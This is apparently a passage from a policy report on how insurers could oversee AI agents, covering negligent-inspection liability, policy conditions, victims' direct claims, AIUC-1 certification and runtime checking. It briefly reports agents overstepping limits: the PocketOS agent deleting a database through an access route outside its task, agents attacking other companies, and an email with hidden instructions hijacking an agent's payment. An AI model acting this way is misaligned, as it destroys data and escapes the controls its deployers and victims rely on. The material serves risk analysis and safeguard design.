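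Insurers also lacked data. For years, most organisations did not have to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers built up their own claims records, but attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

The most telling problem is that cyber insurers' claims files may omit which safeguards were in place. After an attack, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes do not want anyone to record this information, because victims could use it in court. The insurer may then never learn which safeguards work. Anaesthetists, by contrast, made progress by reading this kind of information in insurers' files.

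In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) takes a more favourable view of the same history, arguing that insurers' nervousness about cyber attacks in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, along with encryption and firewalls, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which measures work best. Neither side measures how many attacks the insurers' demands prevented. Riedenstein does not compare insured companies with uninsured ones, and companies had other reasons to adopt multi-factor authentication, including the attacks themselves.

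Insurers plausibly helped. Multi-factor authentication is cheap, most companies can use it, and an insurer can demand it without understanding much about the customer's systems. An AI insurer could likewise require separate backups long before it could judge whether an agent would mistake customer records for duplicates. But if it only asked the deployer to tick a box, it would not discover that the agent's login could also delete the backups, as happened to PocketOS.

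Large customers may get better treatment. Trout heard from people in the industry that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. A few big cyber insurers sell large policies and invest in modelling and prevention, and two consortia have begun to pool data on losses. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout says the evidence justifies "engagement and intervention", not blind optimism. The five-person deployer in the deletion example would benefit little from any of this and would probably still get the questionnaire.

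Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could handle some AI risks well, such as crashes by self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and fairly frequent. They are more doubtful about agents that place unwanted orders or transfer money incorrectly. The deletion falls in between. The traders would notice that their invoices had gone, but people outside the two firms might never learn that an AI agent had deleted them. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather the government make companies report incidents than leave insurers to collect the data. They argue that American cybersecurity would be in better shape if the government had done so twenty years earlier.

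Advising a deployer to separate its backups can reduce harm, but an insurer can also save money by advising the deployer to put as little as possible in writing, which makes a claim harder to prove. Trout considers this kind of help the most serious way that regulation by insurance can fail. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers often shift losses onto customers or victims instead of preventing them, except when the losses are large and widespread enough to threaten the insurer's solvency.

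Direct claims would make both kinds of help more valuable to the insurer, because each would save it a payment it could no longer avoid in other ways. To address this, Trout proposes clearer and stricter liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about. If the traders had to prove only that the agent deleted their records, the insurer would gain little by hiding evidence of a careless setup.

### When an insurer owes victims a careful inspection

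American law does not generally require anyone to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care, partly because other people may hold back once they see that help has arrived. Courts have extended this principle to organisations whose work is supposed to protect others. In 1990, Alabama's supreme court applied it to a trade association that had set standards for diving boards. A negligent-oversight claim against an insurer is based on the same principle.

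The usual wording comes from section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law that Logue discusses along with its later revision. In the deletion example, the traders would have to establish four things:

1. The insurer undertook a service for the deployer, such as reviewing the agent's permissions. Selling a policy is not enough.
2. The insurer should have recognised that the service would help protect people like the traders.
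3. The insurer's work increased the danger, or the insurer took over a duty that the deployer owed the traders, or somebody relied on the work. Any one of these is enough.
4. The insurer did the work carelessly, and this led to the loss.

The case closest to an AI audit is *Deines v. Vermeer* (1990), in which a man who lost his arm in a hay baler sued both the manufacturer and its liability insurer. The insurer had reviewed the baler's design, warning labels and manual, and had suggested improvements. The manufacturer employed no safety engineers and had chosen this insurer partly for its inspections. A federal court in Kansas found no evidence that the insurer had made the baler more dangerous. It nevertheless held that the insurer could be liable, because the insurer had taken on part of the manufacturer's duty to make a safe product and the manufacturer had relied on it. The court refused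 to enforce a policy term stating that the insurer owed no such duty to anyone.

A small deployer that lets its insurer decide whether an agent is safe would be in much the same position as the baler's manufacturer. But the Restatement's rule covers physical harm, and a court might well refuse to extend it to lost invoices. The rule would apply more easily if an agent controlled machinery or a hospital's drug orders.

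Logue's research assistants found 171 reported cases of this kind against insurers, in 41 jurisdictions. Of these, 107 concerned workers' compensation, which pays limited benefits to people hurt at work and generally stops them from suing their employer. An injured worker may sue the insurer because a court could award much more than those benefits. Another 33 involved property insurance, often for boilers and other machines. Logue finds that insurers lose the boiler cases as often as they win them. The baler case was the only one he found against a product liability insurer.

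Many of these cases depend on whether anyone relied on the insurer's inspection. Insurers argue that they inspected only to decide whether to offer cover and at what price, so nobody else should have relied on the result. Some courts accept this. Others hold the insurer to a standard of reasonable care if the customer did rely on the inspection. Courts also disagree about whether to enforce policy terms that disclaim any responsibility for inspections. Louisiana courts have enforced them, some other courts do so only if nobody relied on the inspection, and a few refuse.

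As Logue points out, this gives insurers a perverse reason to tell customers not to rely on their advice. If an insurer knows more about AI agents than a five-person firm does, the firm ought to rely on the insurer's advice. A disclaimer telling the deployer not to rely on an audit report may protect the insurer, but it makes the deployer less likely to act on the report.

### Whether lawsuits put insurers off

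Logue began studying the problem after officials at several large insurers told him that fear of lawsuits made them reluctant to get too involved in customers' safety decisions. He acknowledges that he cannot verify this without data that insurers generally will not share. Avraham and Porat also say this fear is one reason insurers inspect so little, but they cite Logue, so they add no independent evidence.

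The pattern of lawsuits suggests that the threat of being sued is not enough by itself to stop insurers from inspecting. Workers' compensation insurers face by far the most claims, yet they appear to be among the most active inspectors. Motor insurers face almost no such claims but seldom inspect how their customers drive. Logue's count cannot show how much more any of these insurers would inspect if nobody could sue them.

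Avraham and Porat describe another deterrent, which is that an insurer's warning can become evidence against its own customer by showing that the customer knew about the danger. They say this is why many insurers of company directors avoid giving safety advice. Protecting insurers from negligent-oversight claims would not remove this problem. In the AI case, if an audit found a dangerous permission and the deployer ignored it, the audit would help the traders prove carelessness and so cost the insurer money under the policy.

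Twenty American states have statutes that appear to limit these claims, or that insurers argue should limit them. They differ a great deal. Maine's protects insurers from liability for the "furnishing of, or failure to furnish" inspections connected with issuing or renewing property or casualty policies. It would probably cover an AI audit before renewal, but the parties might dispute whether it covers continuous monitoring during the year. California's protects licensed rating organisations, which inspect employers to classify their risk, so it would not obviously protect an insurer that audited an AI agent.

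A researcher could use these differences as a good test by comparing how the number of inspections changed in states that passed immunity laws with how it changed in states that did not. Logue does not report any such study. The nearest evidence is the rise in pollution after the 1996 law on lenders, which made it safer for banks to inspect but left them with less to lose.

### An audit that missed a permission

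Suppose the insurer's engineer spends a few hours reviewing the deployer's agent and approves a login that can delete the client's whole archive. The agent later deletes it, and the traders lose $5 million. The deployer has a $1 million policy and no other assets. With a direct claim, the traders collect $1 million from the insurer whether or not it inspected the agent. Because it did, they can also claim the other $4 million from the insurer if they show that the engineer was careless and that the deployer relied on the approval.

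The table uses invented figures to show how this affects an insurer's choice between no audit, a quick one and a thorough one. It assumes that victims of a deletion win a negligent-oversight claim one time in ten after a quick audit and never after a thorough one. It also assumes that a court would allow the claim for lost data and that the insurer pays every valid claim on the policy.

| Insurer's choice | Cost of audit | Yearly chance of deletion | Expected policy payout | Expected negligent-oversight damages | Total cost with immunity | Total cost if victims can sue |
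|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | $0 | 2.0% | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Quick audit | $3,000 | 1.5% | $15,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 | $24,000 |
| Thorough audit | $6,000 | 1.3% | $13,000 | $0 | $19,000 | $19,000 |

An insurer that victims can't sue chooses the quick audit. A thorough audit would prevent another $10,000 of harm a year for an extra $3,000, but most of that harm is above the policy limit and costs the insurer nothing. If victims can sue, the quick audit becomes the most expensive choice, so the insurer pays for the thorough one. The best argument for keeping negligent-oversight claims is that they can make insurers inspect properly.

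But a small change in costs can lead the insurer to skip the audit. If the thorough audit cost $8,000, the insurer's total would be $21,000, and it would save money by not auditing. The same would be true if courts wrongly blamed the insurer after one in fifty of the deletions that followed a thorough audit. The existing rule may therefore produce the best audit or none, while immunity more reliably produces a mediocre one.

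Logue recognises that immunity would encourage some insurers to start inspecting but might make others that already inspect less careful. He suspects the first effect is larger, but treats the question as empirical.

He also considers a positive duty to inspect whenever a reasonable insurer would. An insurer that skipped the audit could then be sued too, so doing nothing would no longer be safe. If victims won one time in ten, skipping the audit would cost $28,000 in the example, so even a thorough $8,000 audit would be worthwhile. But courts would have to decide after every accident what the insurer ought to have checked. Some insurers would raise their prices, and others would refuse to cover customers whose risks they could not control. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes insurers as already regulating "by withdrawal",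 which makes this a particular danger in the AI market.

Direct claims can also be combined with negligent-oversight claims. Suppose that, without a direct claim, the insurer avoided paying 30 per cent of what it owed under the policy. If victims could sue over bad inspections, skipping the audit would cost the insurer $14,000 and a thorough audit would cost it $15,100, so it would not audit. Adding a direct claim raises those figures to $20,000 and $19,000, which makes the thorough audit cheaper. A legislature could therefore get more inspections by adding a direct claim, even if it still let victims sue over bad inspections, provided that the extra payouts were large enough to outweigh the insurer's fear of a lawsuit.

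Much of the conflict comes from the low policy limit. If the policy covered the full $5 million, the insurer would expect to pay $100,000 a year without an audit. A thorough audit would cut its total cost to $71,000, and a quick one to $78,000. It would choose the thorough audit with or without immunity, since the policy would already pay the traders in full and a second claim would add nothing. Logue therefore suggests giving insurers immunity only when a court finds that the policy limit was adequate for the risk.

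That rule would encourage insurers to sell higher limits without forcing anyone to buy them. Somebody would have to decide what limit was adequate for an agent that might delete one archive or a hundred. The deployer's premium would also have to cover at least $71,000 a year instead of about $19,000. A five-person firm with few assets and no duty to insure would probably not buy the cover.

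## Policy conditions, and what happens when the insured breaks them

An insurer that inspects an agent learns how the deployer had configured it that day. To influence what happens afterwards, the insurer can put conditions in the policy and refuse to pay if the deployer breaks them. A refusal can leave the victims with nothing, so in some kinds of insurance the law makes the insurer pay them anyway, leaving it to seek the money back from its customer. Which rule applies affects how much an insurer gains by checking that its customers meet the conditions.

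### Policy terms for an AI agent

Liability policies require the customer to take precautions and report changes, limit the activities covered, set a deductible, and let the insurer cancel. The table uses invented wording to show how an insurer might adapt these terms for the deployer in the deletion example.

| Kind of term | Possible wording | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Required approval | A person must approve any payment above $5,000 and any deletion of more than 100 records | A busy employee approves everything, or the agent deletes 99 records at a time |
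| Working shutdown | The deployer must be able to stop the agent within a minute, and must test this every month | The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds |
| Limit on covered activities | The policy covers the agent only while it uses a login that cannot delete backups | The agent finds another way in, as happened at PocketOS |
| Duty to keep evidence | The deployer must keep the agent's logs for two years, where the agent cannot alter them | The logs show what the agent did but not why |
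| Duty to report changes | The deployer must notify the insurer before moving the agent to a different model | The developer updates the model without telling the deployer |
| Deductible | The deployer pays the first $50,000 of each loss | The deployer does not have $50,000 |
| Cancellation | The insurer can end the cover on ten days' notice if the deployer breaks a condition | The deployer keeps using the agent without insurance |

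A condition is easier to enforce if a record shows whether the deployer met it. If a policy required "adequate human oversight", the insurer and the deployer would argue after every accident about whether the oversight had been adequate. By contrast, software can record whether somebody approved a particular deletion, though not whether that person read the request first. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest that insurers ask how often human reviewers override an agent. The answer would help insurers judge whether reviewers read the requests, since someone who has approved 10,000 actions in a row probably doesn't.

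Even a precise rule can be hard to apply. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent may do no more than two of three risky things: handle input from untrusted sources, see private data, and either communicate with outsiders or make important internal changes. The deployer's agent reads private invoices and deletes records, so it already does two of the three. But outsiders uploaded those invoices, so a strict insurer might count them as untrusted input and say that the agent breaks the rule. Following the rule would not have prevented the deletion anyway, because the rule protects against people who try to manipulate an agent, and this agent mistook the records for duplicates on its own.

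Some insurers already ask for controls like those in the table. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* reports that they look for strong audit trails and a person who can override the model. Kovrr, a vendor with an interest in selling such controls, adds a documented way to stop the system and a record of where human review applies. But a control that an insurer asks about before selling a policy is not necessarily a condition of payment. If the deployer truthfully says in January that a person approves deletions, then switches approval off in March, it has broken the policy only if the policy required approval to continue. The insurer Chubb advises brokers to ask whether the controls insurers expect are "implicit conditions of cover", which suggests customers can't always tell.

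An insurer that refuses to pay will usually have to prove the breach. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li describes an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, and says it was difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues write that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the deployer's configuration caused a loss. A deployer with poor records might therefore find it easier to get paid than one with good records, unless the policy makes keeping logs a condition.

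### Defences that do not bind victims

In the EU, a motor insurer generally cannot use its customer's dishonesty against the victim of an accident. The leading case is *Fidelidade* (C-287/16), which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2017. According to MIB, the British body that compensates victims of uninsured drivers, the policy was based on a false statement that the vehicle's owner was its main driver. The court held that the insurer could not treat the policy as void against a victim, even if national law let it do so against the customer. The legal commentator Nicholas Bevan (2017) concludes that member states may allow motor insurers such defences only where the EU's motor insurance directives expressly permit them.

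In a later case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mutuelle assurance des travailleurs mutualistes (Matmut) contre TN* (2024), the victim was the person who had lied to the insurer. He bought a policy in France in 2012 and named himself as the only driver, but another man owned the car and usually drove it. The owner had a drink-driving conviction, so an honest application would have led to a higher premium. In 2013 the owner crashed while drunk, injuring the policyholder, who was his passenger. French law treats a contract obtained by this kind of deliberate lie as void, even if the lie had no bearing on the accident. The court ruled that the insurer still had to compensate the policyholder like any other passenger, and could not reclaim the whole payment from him unless the French courts found an abuse of rights, of which it saw no sign.

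Il Sole 24 Ore's *Traffic Accidents* notes that the ruling leaves open whether an insurer could reclaim part of the money in such a case. Marson and Ferris (2024), in *The Motor Vehicles Insurance Directive and the Nullifying of an Insurance Policy?*, worry that the exception for abuse of rights gives insurers' lawyers a new argument. Neither problem would affect the traders in the deletion example, who told the insurer nothing. A simple check of who owned the car might have exposed the lie before the accident, and an insurer has more reason to check if it knows it will have to pay.

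Under the EU rule closest to a broken condition on an AI agent, an insurer can exclude vehicles that do not meet legal requirements on condition and safety, but the exclusion does not bind victims. Exclusions for drivers who have no licence or permission to drive do not bind them either. Britain's rule on missed software updates in automated vehicles similarly leaves an injured pedestrian's claim intact. The EU directive makes an exception for people who chose to get into a car they knew was stolen, and Castellaneta reports that in 2025 the court required the insurer to prove that the passenger knew. A comparable law for AI agents would protect the traders if the deployer had switched off a required safeguard. It might reject the client's claim if the client had asked the deployer to switch it off to save time.

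Italy adopted this arrangement in a 1969 law. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (2026) explains that, up to the policy limit, an insurer could not use the policy's terms against a victim who claimed directly. It could then reclaim from the insured any amount the contract would have let it withhold.

The case before Emiliou, who advises the EU court, shows how long recourse can take. Two men died in 1998 on a motorcycle designed to carry one person. The passenger owned it and held the policy. The insurer paid his family compensation, then demanded it back from them as his heirs because the policy excluded unlawful passengers. In 2020 an Italian court ordered them to repay it and let the insurer deduct what it still owed them from its claim. The family was still fighting that order in 2026. An AI deployer's insurer could rarely recover money through such a deduction, because it would owe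 compensation to the traders and have to reclaim it from someone else.

British motor insurers used to owe a victim nothing if a court declared that they could cancel the policy because the customer had misrepresented or concealed something important. The provision, quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Colley v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (2022), required the insurer to start an action for that declaration no later than three months after the victim started theirs. Marson and Ferris report that Britain and France both effectively ended such defences in 2019. They do not discuss whether insurers then checked applications more carefully, so the argument that removing a defence leads to more checking still rests on reasoning about incentives.

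### Paying the deductible first

American fuel-tank rules remove fewer of the insurer's defences. Tank owners who use private insurance to show that they can pay for leaks must have a policy with wording set by the federal government. That wording, reproduced in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility*, makes the insurer "liable for the payment of amounts within any deductible applicable to the policy" and lets it then demand that money back from the owner.

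Suppose a leak causes $125,000 of damage and the deductible is $50,000. Under an ordinary policy, the insurer could pay $75,000 and leave the victims to collect the rest from the owner. Under the federal wording, the insurer pays all $125,000 and tries to recover $50,000 from the owner. A solvent owner still has the same reason to prevent leaks, and the victims are paid in full even if the owner is insolvent. The insurer bears the risk of insolvency, unless the owner has used another approved method, such as a guarantee, to show that it can pay the deductible.

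An AI insurer under the same rule might ask the deployer for a deposit, which a five-person firm could struggle to pay.

The federal wording also keeps the insurer liable if the owner goes bankrupt. If a policy covers only claims reported while it is in force, the insurer must accept reports for six months after cancelling it, provided the leak began before the policy ended. Otherwise the policy's usual terms and conditions apply. An insurer could therefore still refuse to pay victims because the owner had broken a safety condition, unless another law prevented it.

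### One breach under two rules

Suppose the deployer's policy requires a person to approve any deletion of more than 100 records. The employee who reviews deletions finds the task tedious and switches approval off. The agent then deletes part of the archive, and the traders lose $800,000. The policy limit is $1 million, the deductible is $50,000, and the deployer has assets of $100,000. Assume that the deployer is clearly liable, that its logs prove the breach, and that nobody has legal costs.

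If the law preserves the insurer's defence, the insurer refuses the traders' direct claim. They then sue the deployer, collect its $100,000 and lose the other $700,000. If the law removes the defence and copies the fuel-tank rule, the insurer pays the traders $800,000 and then recovers $100,000 from the deployer. The table compares these results with those of an accident in which the deployer kept to the policy but the employee approved the deletion by mistake.

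| What happened | Traders lose | Deployer loses | Insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee approved the deletion | $0 | $50,000 | $750,000 |
| Approval was off, and the insurer may refuse | $700,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Approval was off, and the insurer must pay | $0 | $100,000 | $700,000 |

The deployer loses the same amount under both rules. A richer deployer, with $2 million, would pay the full $800,000 either way. Removing the defence makes a deployer less afraid to break a condition only if the insurer is less likely to pursue the deployer than the traders would have been. An insurer might decide that a failing firm is not worth suing. But the insurer has lawyers and one large claim, while dozens of traders who have each lost a few thousand dollars may give up.

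For a small deployer, neither threat may be strong enough. Suppose that switching off approval raises the yearly chance of such a deletion from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. The deployer's expected loss rises from $500 to $5,000. If an employee spends two hours a week approving deletions at $50 an hour, approval costs $5,200 a year. The firm then saves a net $700 a year by breaking the condition, while the expected harm rises by $32,000. The deployer with $2 million would expect to lose an extra $39,500, so it would leave approval on.

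### What would change the following year

The insurer's incentives differ much more. Suppose it has many customers like the small deployer, and one in five switches off approval each year. A customer that follows the policy costs the insurer an average of $7,500 a year in claims. A customer with approval switched off costs it nothing if it may refuse claims after a breach, but $35,000 a year, even after recourse, if it must pay.

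An automated check could detect when a deployer has switched off approval and prompt it to switch it back on. If the check always worked, it would prevent an average of $6,400 of harm per customer each year. An insurer that had to pay victims despite the breach would save $5,500 per customer, so a $1,000 check would be worth buying. An insurer that could always prove a breach and refuse to pay would lose $1,500 per customer, plus the price of the check, because claims it could have refused would become claims it had to pay. The insurer has another reason not to check in many legal systems, where it can lose the right to rely on a breach if it knows about the breach and does nothing.

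Real insurers cannot prove every breach. If this one could prove only half of them, a customer with approval off would cost it $18,750 a year, and the check would save $2,250 per customer even with the defence. In this example, the insurer gains from preventing breaches, before the cost of the check, whenever it expects to prove fewer than 80 per cent of them. Better logs help the insurer learn from accidents, but if the law preserves the defence, they could also reduce its reason to prevent breaches by making it easier to refuse claims.

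If the insurer may refuse to pay, its sensible response to the deletion is to keep the condition and spend money on investigating claims. The traders, who recovered one-eighth of their loss, would be wise to keep their own backups. They might also press the client to hire only deployers whose insurers have agreed not to use such defences against victims. The client could issue a login that cannot delete records in bulk.

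If the insurer must pay, it has reason to ask for continuous access to the approval setting. It might prefer a technical lock, such as one that stops the system from deleting more than 100 records without a code held by the client. A lock costs less than recourse against an insolvent firm, and the bored employee cannot simply switch it off. The traders would have less reason to keep backups, although compensation may not make up for the weeks they spend rebuilding their books.

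Premiums would rise too. Without checks, the insurer's average payout per customer would go from $6,000 to $13,000 once it could no longer refuse to pay. With the $1,000 check, the payout and the check together would cost $8,500, still more than the $6,000 under the old rule. Removing defences therefore works best alongside a duty to insure, as does the direct claim itself.

The insurer also needs a quick way to act on what it finds. Under the fuel-tank wording, an insurer must give 60 days' notice before cancelling, or at least 10 days if the owner misrepresented something or did not pay the premium. A deployer that lied about approval in its application would get the shorter notice. One that told the truth and switched approval off later would probably get the full 60 days, during which the insurer in the example would expect to lose about $5,800, compared with $1,000 over ten days. Cancelling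 the policy would not stop the agent from running. A policy could require the deployer to shut the agent down until it had new insurance, but a deployer that had already ignored one condition might ignore that too. The client could enforce the shutdown more reliably by withdrawing the agent's login when the insurance ended.

### Rewriting a condition as a limit on cover

A law that stops insurers from relying on broken conditions gives them a reason to rewrite those conditions as limits on what the policy covers. Instead of requiring a person to approve large deletions, the policy could cover only "deletions that a person has approved". A deployer that switched off approval would then break no condition, but the insurer would owe the traders nothing because the policy never covered that loss. The EU's motor directive deals with this by making certain exclusions ineffective against victims,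 whether or not the policy calls them conditions. A law for AI agents would need a similar list of exclusions, perhaps covering missing approval, excessive permissions, unreported model changes and lost logs.

Insurers could still limit what they owe in other ways. Salangsang warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover may have only $500,000 for AI losses. In the worked example, a $500,000 limit would leave the traders at least $200,000 short even if the insurer had no defence. Some insurers may exclude AI losses altogether, for example with the standard generative AI exclusion that, according to Fenwick, an industry body introduced in January 2026. If a legislature removes defences without setting a minimum amount and scope of cover, insurers may therefore have little left to pay or to supervise.

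Legislators who want to keep some defences could restrict them to breaches that contributed to the loss. Suppose the deployer forgot to report a change of model, but the old model would have deleted the records too. Under a rule as strict as the French law on deliberate lies, the insurer could still refuse to pay because of the breach. Requiring the insurer to prove that the breach contributed to the loss would protect the traders and encourage insurers to insist on conditions that prevent accidents. But the parties would then have to argue about what a different model would have done, which may be hard to establish when the same agent can respond differently to the same instruction.

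## How insurers assess and price AI agents today

An insurer can owe money for an AI agent's mistake without knowing that its customer uses agents. This is probably usual in late 2026, because most cover for agents comes from policies that don't mention AI. A few new companies instead test an agent thousands of times before offering cover, or offer to block its risky actions as it works. They mostly operate where victims have no general right to claim directly against insurers, so they must have other reasons for doing this.

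### Agents in ordinary policies

The deployer in the deletion example might have a cyber policy, a professional liability policy for mistakes in its services, and a general liability policy for injuries and damaged property. If these policies don't mention AI, they may still cover what its agent does. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues believe that these three kinds of policy carry the vast majority of the risk from AI agents, and that insurers have not priced it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells separate AI cover and so benefits if others share this view. The view is also hard to check, because an insurer that never asked about agents has no record of which customers use them.

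The actuary James Li gives hypothetical examples of where such losses might fall. If an agent leaks its login details while connecting to another company's service, the loss belongs under a cyber policy. If it misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, that is a professional mistake, which belongs under a professional liability policy. If two firms' agents exchange client details while working on a shared task, either policy might apply. When a customer has bought the two policies from different insurers, each insurer could say the other should pay, and a victim with a direct claim would have to work out which one to sue.

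Underwriters may not be looking closely at how their customers use AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap does not measure how wrong the underwriters are. Businesses' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, according to the same report. An insurer that set a premium in January based on a customer's revenue could be covering several times as much work by agents by December without charging more.

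### Cyber losses with no outside attacker

Cyber insurers have a particular reason to revise their policies, which are written for losses caused by intruders. No intruder caused the deletion in the example. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, but that coverage often pays only for the customer's own lost income, not for what the customer owes other people.

The wording is even harder to apply when an agent leaves its owner's systems and attacks another company, as several had done by August 2026. For the company under attack, this looks like an ordinary hack, and its cyber policy may well pay. But the owner's insurer would have to decide whether the attack was a security failure, a professional mistake or a deliberate act, which liability policies usually exclude. Li cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that AI agents have no intentions, so the law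 holds the people or companies behind them responsible. On that view, the exclusion should apply only if the owner intended the attack.

Manipulated agents fall somewhere between these cases. A criminal might send an email with hidden instructions to make a payment, and the agent might obey them. The attacker is an outsider but never logs in, and the agent makes the harmful payment with its own valid access.

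Courts commonly read unclear policy wording against the insurer that wrote it, so an insurer that doesn't revise unclear wording may have to pay for losses it never priced. It can rewrite the policy to exclude an agent's mistakes, or to cover them and charge for the cover. Whether the insurer covers these mistakes may matter more to the traders than whom they can sue.

### Policies written for AI

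Affirmative cover expressly includes specified AI losses. AgentInsured's *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026) counted at least twelve insurers or programmes offering a meaningful amount of it by April 2026, mostly in American specialist markets and at Lloyd's. HSB, a subsidiary of the German reinsurer Munich Re, sold cover to small businesses with ordinary commercial limits. Testudo offered up to $9.25 million, and another insurer offered $25 million. AIUC claims limits of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if they cooperate much more than they do now.

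These products do not all protect the same people. Munich Re has for several years insured AI companies' promises about how well their models will perform. That helps a customer whose model is less accurate than the seller promised, but would do nothing for the traders. Cover from Armilla, a Canadian company, is closer to what they need. Lloyd's *Armilla AI* describes the company's cover for legal and operational losses from algorithmic errors, invented answers, and "model drift" (a model becoming less accurate as conditions change). Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million* describes a startup that scores AI agents and then insures against incidents in which an agent acts on its own.

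The company that assesses the AI agent is often not the one that pays the claim. Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. AIUC also works through partners, which The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) describes as some of the largest insurance companies. Klaimee arranges its cover through another firm, Algorithmic Insurance Services. Managing general agents usually earn a commission on the premiums they bring in, which rewards them for selling policies. Insurers often add a share of the profits to reward them for selecting risks carefully. If victims could claim directly, they would sue the insurer, and the managing general agent would be affected only through its contract with that insurer.

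Apart from the Lloyd's market, AgentInsured knew of no European insurer selling dedicated AI policies to businesses. Polish law already lets victims claim directly under any liability policy, including one that covers an AI agent without mentioning it. Direct claims in Europe today therefore mostly concern policies whose insurers have done the least to assess agents.

### Certification under AIUC-1

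AIUC publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Some controls require paperwork, such as a plan for responding when the agent seriously harms a customer. Others require technical safeguards. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists one that stops an agent from using its tools to take unauthorised actions or see restricted information. Where the law permits, a certified company must also log what its agent does so that somebody can investigate afterwards.

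Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) explains how a company gets certified. Schellman sells the certification audits and was the first firm AIUC authorised to carry them out.

1. The company chooses which agents to put forward, usually starting with those that have the most freedom or the most sensitive data.
2. AIUC's staff compare the agents, policies and safeguards with the standard, and help the company fix what is missing.
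3. AIUC tests the agents. It checks for invented answers, leaked data, harmful output, unsafe use of tools, and obedience to instructions that an attacker has hidden in something the agent reads.
4. An independent auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

The process usually takes four to eight weeks. Other auditors now offer it, including BSI, which audits policies and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Sensiba, another auditor, says the auditor must examine the running agent's code, configuration and logs. This goes well beyond the questionnaires most cyber insurers use.

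An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and tests must take place at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells a certified customer service agent. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who wants to know how the agent has performed since then has to ask for the latest test results. A failed test matters for insurance only if the policy lets the insurer demand repairs, raise the price or end the cover before the next renewal.

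AIUC-1 certification gives a company access to insurance. AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports that certification made ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, eligible for the AIUC policy it bought. The tests included more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other attempts to make the agents fail. None of the auditors or customers cited here explains how much a better score would reduce the premium, so AIUC-1 is better evidence that agents are inspected before they are insured than that premiums are based on risk.

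Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results in place of some of the missing claims history. They write that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so past losses soon become a poor guide. But even a perfect test result leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests, an insurer could be 95 per cent confident only that the agent fails less than about once in 1,700 attempts. At that rate, an agent doing 100,000 similar tasks a year would fail about 60 times. Its real failure rate may be much lower, since tests that use deliberate attacks are harder than ordinary work, or higher on some unusual task that the tests missed.

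Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, objects in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The company seeking certification also chooses and pays its auditor. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took money from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings. AIUC's founders answer that careless certification would cost their own insurance business money. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1* features one of them, Rajiv Dattani, discussing the link with insurance through Lloyd's, and describes that link as giving the tester a stake in the result. The strength of that incentive depends on how AIUC and its partners divide each loss.

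AIUC-1 also does not define an AI agent, so the company decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit includes. This is a serious limitation for the traders, because the maker of the deployer's agent might hold a certificate for its product, but the audit would not have examined the login that the client gave to a five-person firm. The standard can also apply to a deployer's own setup, but a firm that small is unlikely to spend weeks on an audit for one agent that removes duplicates.

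None of these sources compares the losses of certified and uncertified companies. Such a comparison would have the same weakness as the comparison among Massachusetts anaesthetists, because companies that volunteer for certification may already be more careful.

### Checking each action as it happens

Harbor, a San Francisco startup that announced $10 million in funding in October 2026, proposes to check an AI agent's decisions before they take effect. An annual audit cannot stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges from Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) relays the company's account of its product. Harbor finds all the agents a customer is running and measures the risk of each. It then checks every decision against the customer's own rules and blocks any decision that breaks them. It measures an agent's risk again whenever the model,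 tools or data change, and insures the risk that remains.

This would address several weaknesses of ordinary policy conditions. For instance, a deployer would not have to remember to report a new model, as long as Harbor could detect the change. If the deployer required approval to delete more than 100 records, Harbor could hold an agent's request to do so until somebody approved it.

Harbor can enforce a rule only if one exists, so it would have nothing to enforce if a deployer told its agent to remove duplicates and set no limit. The agent would also have to send its requests through Harbor's system. At PocketOS, the agent found an access route unrelated to its task, and a check on the expected route might have missed it.

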